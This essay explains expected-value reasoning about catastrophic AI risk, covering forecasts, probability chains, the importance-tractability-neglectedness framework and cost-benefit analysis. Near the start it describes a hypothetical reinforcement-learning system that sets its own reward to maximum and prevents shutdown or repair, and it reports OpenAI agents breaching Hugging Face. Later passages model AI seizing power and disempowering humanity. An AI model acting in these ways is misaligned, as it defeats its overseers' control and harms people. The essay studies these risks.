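# Expected-value reasoning about catastrophic AI risk when transformative AI is not the likely outcome

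## The comparison and the basic calculation

Expected-value reasoning about AI risk is a method for deciding how much money and work to spend on preventing a disaster that will probably not happen. People who use it compare catastrophe from transformative AI with present-day harm. Transformative AI is AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and present-day harm is the damage that current AI systems do. Someone can doubt that transformative AI will arrive in the next ten or twenty years and still rank its catastrophes first, because a modest probability (here, roughly 1% to 20% within that period) multiplied by a very large loss can exceed a smaller loss that is certain.

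By December 2026, many forecasters no longer think the probability of transformative AI is modest. Expected-value reasoning still matters over short periods and for people whose estimates are low. It also matters more widely because catastrophe is less likely than transformative AI.

One example of present-day harm is the the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI then brought in two outside groups to investigate, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). An incident like this has a date and a known victim, and people can calculate its cost. The agents were a present system, meaning any AI in use now. Present systems include general-purpose models that fall short of transformative AI, as well as narrow systems built for a limited range of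 tasks, such as classifying images or recommending videos.

The example for catastrophe has to be hypothetical. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most of a numerical reward. A system that plays Atari games gets the game score as its reward and learns to play well. A later system that was much better at learning and could act outside the game could set its own reward sensor to report the maximum forever, and keep people from switching it off or repairing it. Formally, that would be a correct solution to the problem its designers set. It might never show up in testing, because a system would need considerable skill and real-world data to find it. Karnofsky worried about a highly capable system of this sort acting unchecked with powerful technologies at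 its disposal. He also worried about misuse, for instance by terrorists or authoritarian governments.

Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills billions of people. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a $600 bicycle left outside a station all year has a 5% chance of being stolen, the expected loss is $30 (0.05 × $600). The owner will actually lose either $600 or nothing, but the expected loss is the figure to compare with the price of a lock. A $10 lock that cuts the chance of theft to 2% lowers the expected loss to $12. That reduction of $18 is more than the lock's price, even though the bicycle probably wouldn't have been stolen without it.

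### How the argument entered philanthropy

Donors were arguing about this well before 2016. In the comments on a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), Paul Crowley wrote that a donor need not be confident that a gift will reduce a risk, as long as the expected reduction is not negligible. Another commenter, Jonah S., agreed but thought that in practice donors have to be especially careful to check that the organisation makes a positive difference at all.

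Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, was then a sceptic. GiveWell had looked at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, and he argued in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) that the Institute's case was poorly argued. He also rejected the idea that even a small chance of the Institute being right was reason enough to support it. By September 2016 he had changed his mind. He wrote for Open Philanthropy that he had first assumed the relevant experts had good reasons for being unconcerned, but after getting to know AI researchers better he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

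Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he led, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its argument for making AI risk a priority rests on a definition and a forecast, both of which come from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rough definition of transformative AI is the one given above. A more detailed version lists three kinds of system, any of which would probably qualify:

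- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI that could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or jobs earning over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

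None of these requires a machine with every human ability, but they still set a high bar. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that readers kept taking the term to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

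Karnofsky forecast that transformative AI had a probability of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness" of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. "Robustness" here means that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would still give a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident it would give at least 1%.

Surveys and trends in computing power were not his main reasons, though an outsider might expect them to be. The survey he found most useful, from 2014, asked AI researchers when machines would have a 10% chance of being able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024. He suspected that respondents were answering off the cuff, and that people who answer such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about the technology. He thought trends in computing power settled little.

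A long series of conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, influenced Karnofsky more. The main question was whether AI would need a separate insight for every intellectual task or whether a few general methods would cover most of them. Deep learning, the training of large layered networks on data, was evidence for general methods. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest dropped from 28.2% to 3.6%, below a trained human's 5.1%, and the same broad approach was working on speech and the board game Go. The advisers and three other researchers were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list was not obviously long, many items might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky thought there was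 a real possibility that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough, and the combined estimate of the people working on the list was 10% or higher.

Karnofsky also had to explain why this was not the argument he had rejected in 2012, usually called Pascal's mugging. In that argument, someone names an enormous payoff, nobody can prove that its probability is very low, and the payoff outweighs everything else. Karnofsky answered that his 10% came from an investigation, and that he would have given a much lower figure if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied or if the advisers had been more pessimistic about progress. A person can also distinguish 10% from nearby probabilities. For example, he gave 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

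I find no trick in this answer, but an outsider could check very little of it.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the view rested on undocumented conversations, that the advisers were friends and not a representative sample, and that he did not expect the essay to convince strangers.

That was enough, though, for a funder working with expected values to act on. Karnofsky judged the stakes to be so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's US policy work that they more than made up for a discount of "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". Had he thought the 20-year probability negligible, he would have kept AI risk as a focus area but ranked it lower. The two essays quantify only the probability that transformative AI arrives, and don't estimate the probability of catastrophe, the death toll or how much risk a grant would remove.

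### The calculation

Written out in full, the argument needs four quantities:

> Benefit per dollar = P(transformative AI in the period) × P(catastrophe given transformative AI) × share of the risk removed per dollar × size of the loss

The matching line for present-day harm is shorter, because the harm is already happening and needs no probability of arrival:

> Benefit per dollar = current harm × share removed per dollar

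Both lines give cost-effectiveness, the expected benefit per dollar. They must cover the same period and use the same unit, which can be lives or money. Governments convert lives to money using the value of a statistical life, the sum at which they price small reductions in many people's risk of death.

Invented round numbers can illustrate the longer calculation. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5%, and the expected loss is 10 million lives. If $100 million of safety work removes 1% of that risk, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. If the work removes only 0.01% of the same risk, the cost rises to $100,000 per life, even though the danger is just as large.

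The break-even probability is the probability of transformative AI at which the two lines are equal. Below it, the dollar does more good if spent on reducing present-day harm.

The probability of catastrophe should already allow for the precautions people will take anyway. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because of such precautions. The share of the risk removed can be negative. He thought it was easy to do harm in this field, for example by feeding exaggerated press coverage that leads to premature regulation. The same dollar can count in both lines if it pays for a method that makes present systems safe and still works on transformative AI.

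### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders seldom estimate the share removed per dollar in one go. They usually split the product into importance, tractability and neglectedness, a scheme that Karnofsky developed around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, and EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out the definitions:

- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
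- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the middle units and leaves good done per extra person or dollar. In the calculation above, importance is the two probabilities times the size of the loss, and tractability times neglectedness is the share of the risk removed per dollar. More loosely, tractability is the share of a problem that a given amount of extra money or work removes, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets that amount at a doubling of current effort. If a field spends $100 million a year and a doubling would remove 1% of the risk, the invented numbers again give about $1,000 per life.

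The scheme uses expected values throughout. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, but acknowledges that a risk-averse person might not value them equally.

Neglectedness matters because funding has diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million). Tuberculosis therefore causes roughly twelve times as many deaths per research dollar. This is a reason to look at tuberculosis first, but it doesn't show that the next dollar would achieve more there.

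*Against neglectedness* objects that if the middle terms cancel, their values do not matter, and only the good done per extra dollar remains. The algebra is right, but the parts are sometimes easier to measure than the whole, a practical defence that *Evaluation frameworks* also accepts. *Evaluation frameworks* adds, however, that people mostly choose between interventions rather than causes, and someone considering a particular project may do better to estimate its effects directly.

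### The larger loss and the next dollar

The next dollar is best spent where it reduces expected loss the most, which is not always where the expected loss is largest. The bicycle's owner also has a phone, with a 50% chance of a cracked screen that would cost $40 to repair. That expected loss is $20, less than the bicycle's $30. A $2 case that halves the chance of a crack reduces the expected loss by $10, or $5 per dollar spent, so it is a better first purchase than the lock, which saves $1.80 per dollar.

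80,000 Hours uses the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about it. Karnofsky drew the same distinction for AI in an early post on GiveWell's blog. He saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Tractability was still his biggest reservation in 2016, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on something so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile.

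The three-part scheme is also at its least reliable when comparing AI catastrophe with present-day harm. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on such back-of-the-envelope estimates, argues that they are reliable for narrow problems of a similar type, such as malaria and diabetes. With broad or speculative problems, it is easy to count the whole danger under importance when the money can affect only a small part of it. In the essay's example, someone redraws a cause's boundary to include neighbouring problems that are worth 1,000 times as much and that hardly anyone works on. If they then apply the rule of thumb that tractability seldom varies more than 100-fold, the cause looks at least ten times better, even though the dollar still goes to the same place. A donor who pays for technical research should therefore count only the part of the catastrophe risk that such research could remove.

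Coefficient Giving's own practice is less numerical than the formula might suggest. It finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less informative for individual grants against catastrophic risks, because the results are so hard to measure, and relies more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against each other (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Over the past decade it has also come to put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge a few years ahead. That shift favours the problem with the larger expected loss and reduces the influence of the least certain factor in the product.

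AI risk has quickly become less neglected. When Open Philanthropy first looked into the field in 2015, the main gift it identified was $10 million from Elon Musk. By 2026 a single group, Redwood Research, was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan reported that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, a tenfold rise in spending on a problem cuts the value of the next dollar to about a tenth. In the invented example, that would raise the cost of saving a life from $1,000 to $10,000, with every probability unchanged.

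## How likely transformative AI and a catastrophe are within a given period

The calculation starts with the probability that transformative AI arrives and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Neither can be estimated from historical frequencies, so people usually break the risk into a chain of events and multiply the probability of each event given the ones before it. In a two-step version, the philosopher Toby Ord gives AI that surpasses humans a 50% chance of arriving within a century and a 20% chance of then leading to an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 10%.

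Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) covers the years to 2070 and has six links. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- Building highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
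- Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to about 10%. Splitting an estimate into many steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it also lowers the result. Someone who thinks each of six steps is 80% likely ends up at 26%, which may be a lower risk than they meant to suggest.

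Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, wanted to know what society should pay to avoid extinction by AI. Their chain has a fork in it:

> P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

"Doom" here means human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the four terms are:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period. Their bar is high, since machines must do every economically valuable task better than humans, unaided.
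- p₂ is the probability, given arrival, that AI takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the probability, given a takeover, that the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability, given a takeover by AI whose goals were good at first, that nobody can correct those goals when circumstances change or a flaw comes to light.

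The first product covers AI that is misaligned from the outset. The second covers AI that starts out aligned but goes wrong later, which is why it includes the factor (1 − p₃).

In one row, Growiec and Prettner set p₁ at 0.2 and the other three probabilities at 0.1. The first product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2%, the second is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18%, and the total is 0.38%. They chose these inputs to illustrate a total that a group of skilled forecasters had already given, so the result is not independent evidence that the risk is 0.38%. They knew of no survey that had asked experts for the four values separately.

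Very different inputs can also give nearly the same total. Setting all four terms to 0.5 gives 19%, and setting arrival to 1 and the other three to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives almost the same figure. But on learning that transformative AI had arrived, someone using the first set of inputs would double their estimate, while someone using the second would not change theirs.

The formula also counts no existential risk from AI without a takeover, though Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. Partly for this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give a probability and want separate evidence for each step of each pathway. Misuse can do great harm with AI that has little autonomy, for example, so a chain that includes autonomy as a step omits that danger. To get the total risk, we multiply the probabilities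 of the steps within each pathway, then add the results across pathways, less any overlap. A single chain therefore gives too low a total even if every number in it is right.

### The case that arrival is unlikely

One way to get a low p₁ is to ignore almost everything about how AI works. *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) summarises an estimate based only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they had used, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. The estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky also considered other evidence, and his own estimate was above 10% by 2036, much as it had been in 2016, and about two thirds by 2100.

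Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a much lower estimate, 0.4%, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions. Someone has to invent the necessary algorithms (60%), and the resulting systems have to learn faster than humans (40%). The cost of running the AI has to fall below $25 for work that takes a human an hour (16%), robots have to become good and cheap (60%), and the production of chips and power has to grow enormously (46%). The other five conditions are that regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression don't cause delays.

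The deadline is 17 years away, so nobody can yet call this forecast wrong. Progress since 2023 has mostly affected the software links, but raising both of them to 100% lifts the result only to 1.7%. The 16% for cost holds the result down far more, and raising it to 80% as well brings the total to about 8%, well inside the modest range. Success at one link probably also makes the others more likely than the figures allow, because software that could do most human research could presumably help develop chips and robots.

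### Forecasts of arrival in 2026

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

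The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, both groups' forecasts had shifted toward higher levels, and the superforecasters' had shifted more.

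Levels 9 and 10 most closely match transformative AI, and together they total 35%. That is above the modest range but not high enough to count as likely.

Experts in the same wave also forecast AGI under a strict definition. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel also had to agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

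For nearly the same date, the same panel gives a 70% chance of something at least as big as electricity, 35% for something at least as big as agriculture, and about 20% for strict AGI. The comparison is rough because the first two figures are averages and the third comes from medians. Two people with identical views about the future could still report 20% and 70% if they used different definitions.

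The wording of the question has changed AI researchers' answers even more. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them (Grace, Korzekwa et al., 2025), the median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median date for every *occupation* was 2116. A year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Growiec and Prettner report that the median date for transformative AI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 2032 in April 2026.

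It also matters whether transformative AI is defined by what AI can do or by what it has done to the world. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million reward each, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to the same review. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and AI solved other famous open problems that autumn.

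The economist Jason Furman nonetheless wrote in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". Economists had more or less expected this. In a survey described in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but barely raised their forecasts of economic growth, because electricity and personal computers had taken decades to show up in the statistics. So if transformative AI is defined as having effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, even someone impressed by the mathematics could reasonably give it a modest probability over five or ten years.

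### Forecasts of catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophe differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey of the same panel, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered once for a world of slow progress, in which AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once for a world of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

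*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent months trying to change each other's minds. The tournament also used the 10% threshold, and it defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 1,321 people answered that version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

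| What counts | Who answered | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts, 2026 | By 2030 | Slow progress 0.08%, rapid 1% |
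| Same | Same | By 2050 | Slow 1%, rapid 5% |
| Same | Same | By 2100 | Slow 2%, rapid 10% |
| Same | 2022 tournament | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 tournament | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

The probability of a "catastrophe by 2030" can thus be above 10% or below 0.1%, depending on the definition. Ordinary fraud might come close to the $100 billion threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the panel's experts gave a 25% chance that this figure will reach $93 billion by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. A global catastrophe that kills billions would exceed even the threshold of 10% of humanity (over 800 million deaths), so it must be less likely still.

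The slow-progress figures matter most for someone who doubts that transformative AI is near. Rapid progress raises the risk by 2050 about fivefold, but the risk is still 1% if progress is slow until 2030. AI can stay unimpressive until 2030 and become dangerous afterwards, and some routes to mass death don't require AI that outperforms people at everything.

Combining the slow and rapid figures into one requires a probability for each scenario. The panel's first report appeared to give a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been rapid. The two can differ, because someone quite sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the mistake, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

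Estimates also depend on what forecasters assume people will do about the danger. In the late-2025 study, the number of risks estimated at above 10% fell from 18 to five when respondents assumed pragmatic mitigations were in place. Most surveys don't specify which precautions to assume.

### Converting between periods

A forecast for 2100 can't be set beside a budget for the next ten years without some conversion. If the risk is constant, the probability of surviving a century is the probability of surviving a decade multiplied by itself ten times. Ord's estimate for existential risk from all causes is one in six, or about 17% over a century. Then:

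> Risk per decade = 1 − (1 − 0.17)^(1/10) ≈ 1.85%

Dividing a 17% risk over a century by ten gives 1.7% per decade, which is close enough here. The shortcut is less accurate for larger risks. A 50% risk over a century is 6.7% per decade, while dividing by ten would give 5%.

Constant risk is a poor assumption for AI because most of the risk arises only once systems capable of taking over exist, and it may fall again if people learn to control them. The assumption is reasonable for asteroids, since new technology doesn't make them more likely to hit.

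Spreading a long-range forecast evenly over time can produce a large error, so a ten-year forecast is a better source for a ten-year figure. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that would put about 0.2% before the end of 2030, but their actual forecast for 2030 was 0.01%, about twenty times lower. The 2026 panel's slow-progress figures are also uneven, implying a risk of roughly 0.2% a decade until 2030, 0.5% a decade from then until 2050, and 0.2% a decade for the rest of the century.

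### The mean and the median of an uncertain chain

People who estimate the probabilities in these chains are rarely sure of them. Suppose a chain has two links, and each link's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are unrelated, the product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, and about 20 of those 25 percentage points come from the 81% case.

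An expected-value calculation uses the mean probability of catastrophe, because the median describes a typical case and most of the expected deaths come from atypical ones. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the mean of 25% gives an expected toll of 250 million, and a donor who used the median of 9% would count only 90 million.

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's chain, assuming AGI arrives. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, and built 5,000 chains by drawing one respondent's answer at random for each link. Treating the answers as certain had given a risk of 18.7%, but about half of the random chains came out below 3%, and around 5% came out above 50%. One very low link makes the whole chain's probability low, and a high link elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability can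 exceed 100%.

Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. This calculation converts each chain's probability into odds, multiplies all 5,000 together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. A commenter on the essay objected that this was the wrong average for anyone placing a bet, and said the ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%. Bates answered that both averages hide the distribution, which was the point of the essay.

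The commenter was right about betting, and spending money on a risk is a kind of bet. Bates's average is useful earlier, when someone is pooling several forecasters' opinions and doesn't want one extreme answer to dominate. The same choice comes up in the 2023 survey, where the mean was three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A donor first has to decide how much to trust those researchers, and should then take an ordinary mean over whatever uncertainty remains.

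Random drawing also treats the links as unrelated, which they may not be. If the two links in the invented example are always both 10% or both 90%, the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Grossi (2025) makes a similar point in *What are the odds?* about models in which several layers of protection must all fail. Because the layers are related, someone with no evidence either way should expect a higher probability of doom than such a model first suggests.

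### The dispute over reliability

All of this assumes that the inputs are worth averaging. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that they aren't, at least for governments. They say a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as an astronomer does to work out the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on a good track record.

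Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

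The estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, compared with the researchers' 16.2%.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people who decline to give such estimates still make them, only vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is also a forecast, and one might ask by how much. She also argued that a forecast can be useful even if the event has no close precedents. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while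 newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

The Ukraine case is good evidence against the claim that unusual events can't be forecast, but it does little to answer the argument about tiny probabilities, because none of the probabilities in that case was tiny and the question was settled within months. Hickman suggested that people who have repeatedly been right about AI's progress probably understand it better, and so deserve more trust about its risks.

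The tournament has since provided a test of this. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

The same results count against another of their claims, that superforecasters deserve more trust here than AI experts. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of catastrophe, had underestimated it more. This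 is some reason to distrust a low overall estimate that rests mainly on a low p₁, but it doesn't show that the higher estimates of catastrophe are correct, because AI could progress quickly without causing a catastrophe.

One-year forecasts of AI capabilities seem to have become more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts, provided the milestone is clear and meaningful outside the test.

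They also limit their objection to public policy, where a government has to justify restricting people's freedom to citizens who may reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, which include a philanthropist choosing between grants. The philanthropist's numbers are no better than the government's, but the philanthropist still has to allocate the money, and any way of dividing it implies some view of the probability. A donor can try the calculation at 0.1%, 1% and 10% and see whether the choice of grant changes.

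## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today

The calculation needs an estimate of the loss as well as probabilities. Arguments about extinction often count everyone who might otherwise have lived. That makes the loss enormous, but many people don't think it would be a loss if those people never existed. Governments usually count deaths among their own citizens and assign them a monetary value. If preventing an AI catastrophe is worth the money by that measure, the case for prevention doesn't depend on a theory about future generations.

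### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This isn't the price of any particular person's life, since someone facing certain death would presumably pay everything they had.

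Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by surveying people or by observing their choices. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

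Agencies also give less weight to benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved in ten years counts for 74% of a life saved now, and at 7% it counts for 51%.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They project that it would cost the US government less than $400 billion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is at least 5 billion deaths. The benefit to Americans follows in five steps:

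1. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine. If Americans face the same danger as everyone else, each has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
2. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
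4. At $7 million each, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's values, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

Some of the people saved in 2035 would be children born after the decision. Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans already alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the years of life saved. Counting only those years lowers the benefit to $517 billion. The package still passes the cost-benefit test, and it would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.077 percentage points.

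Most of these inputs are conservative, but the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that differ wherever we are uncertain about our own, and think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their best estimate is five times higher. The result also depends on the value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the benefit is about $412 billion, which only just covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth unless it cut the risk by more than 0.1 points.

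Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, nearly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth funding just to prevent another pandemic as bad as Covid-19, which cost the US an estimated $16 trillion. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI spending achieved nothing, so the AI spending needs a separate test.

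On the same figures, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.0015 percentage points ($10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1), or 0.0019 points if only Americans now alive count. Suppose transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.05%, and the work has to remove about 3% of it to break even, or 4% if only living Americans count. If the risk is 0.5%, as in the first invented example, the work has to remove only about 0.3% or 0.4% of it.

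The whole package is supposed to cut a ten-year risk of 1.85% by 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth. If spending $10 billion on AI also removed a twentieth of AI risk, it would break even for living Americans at a risk of about 0.036%. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe once it arrives, that risk corresponds to a 0.7% chance of its arrival within the decade. Even someone who firmly doubts that it will arrive by then might accept that probability, but might well doubt that $10 billion would remove a twentieth of the risk.

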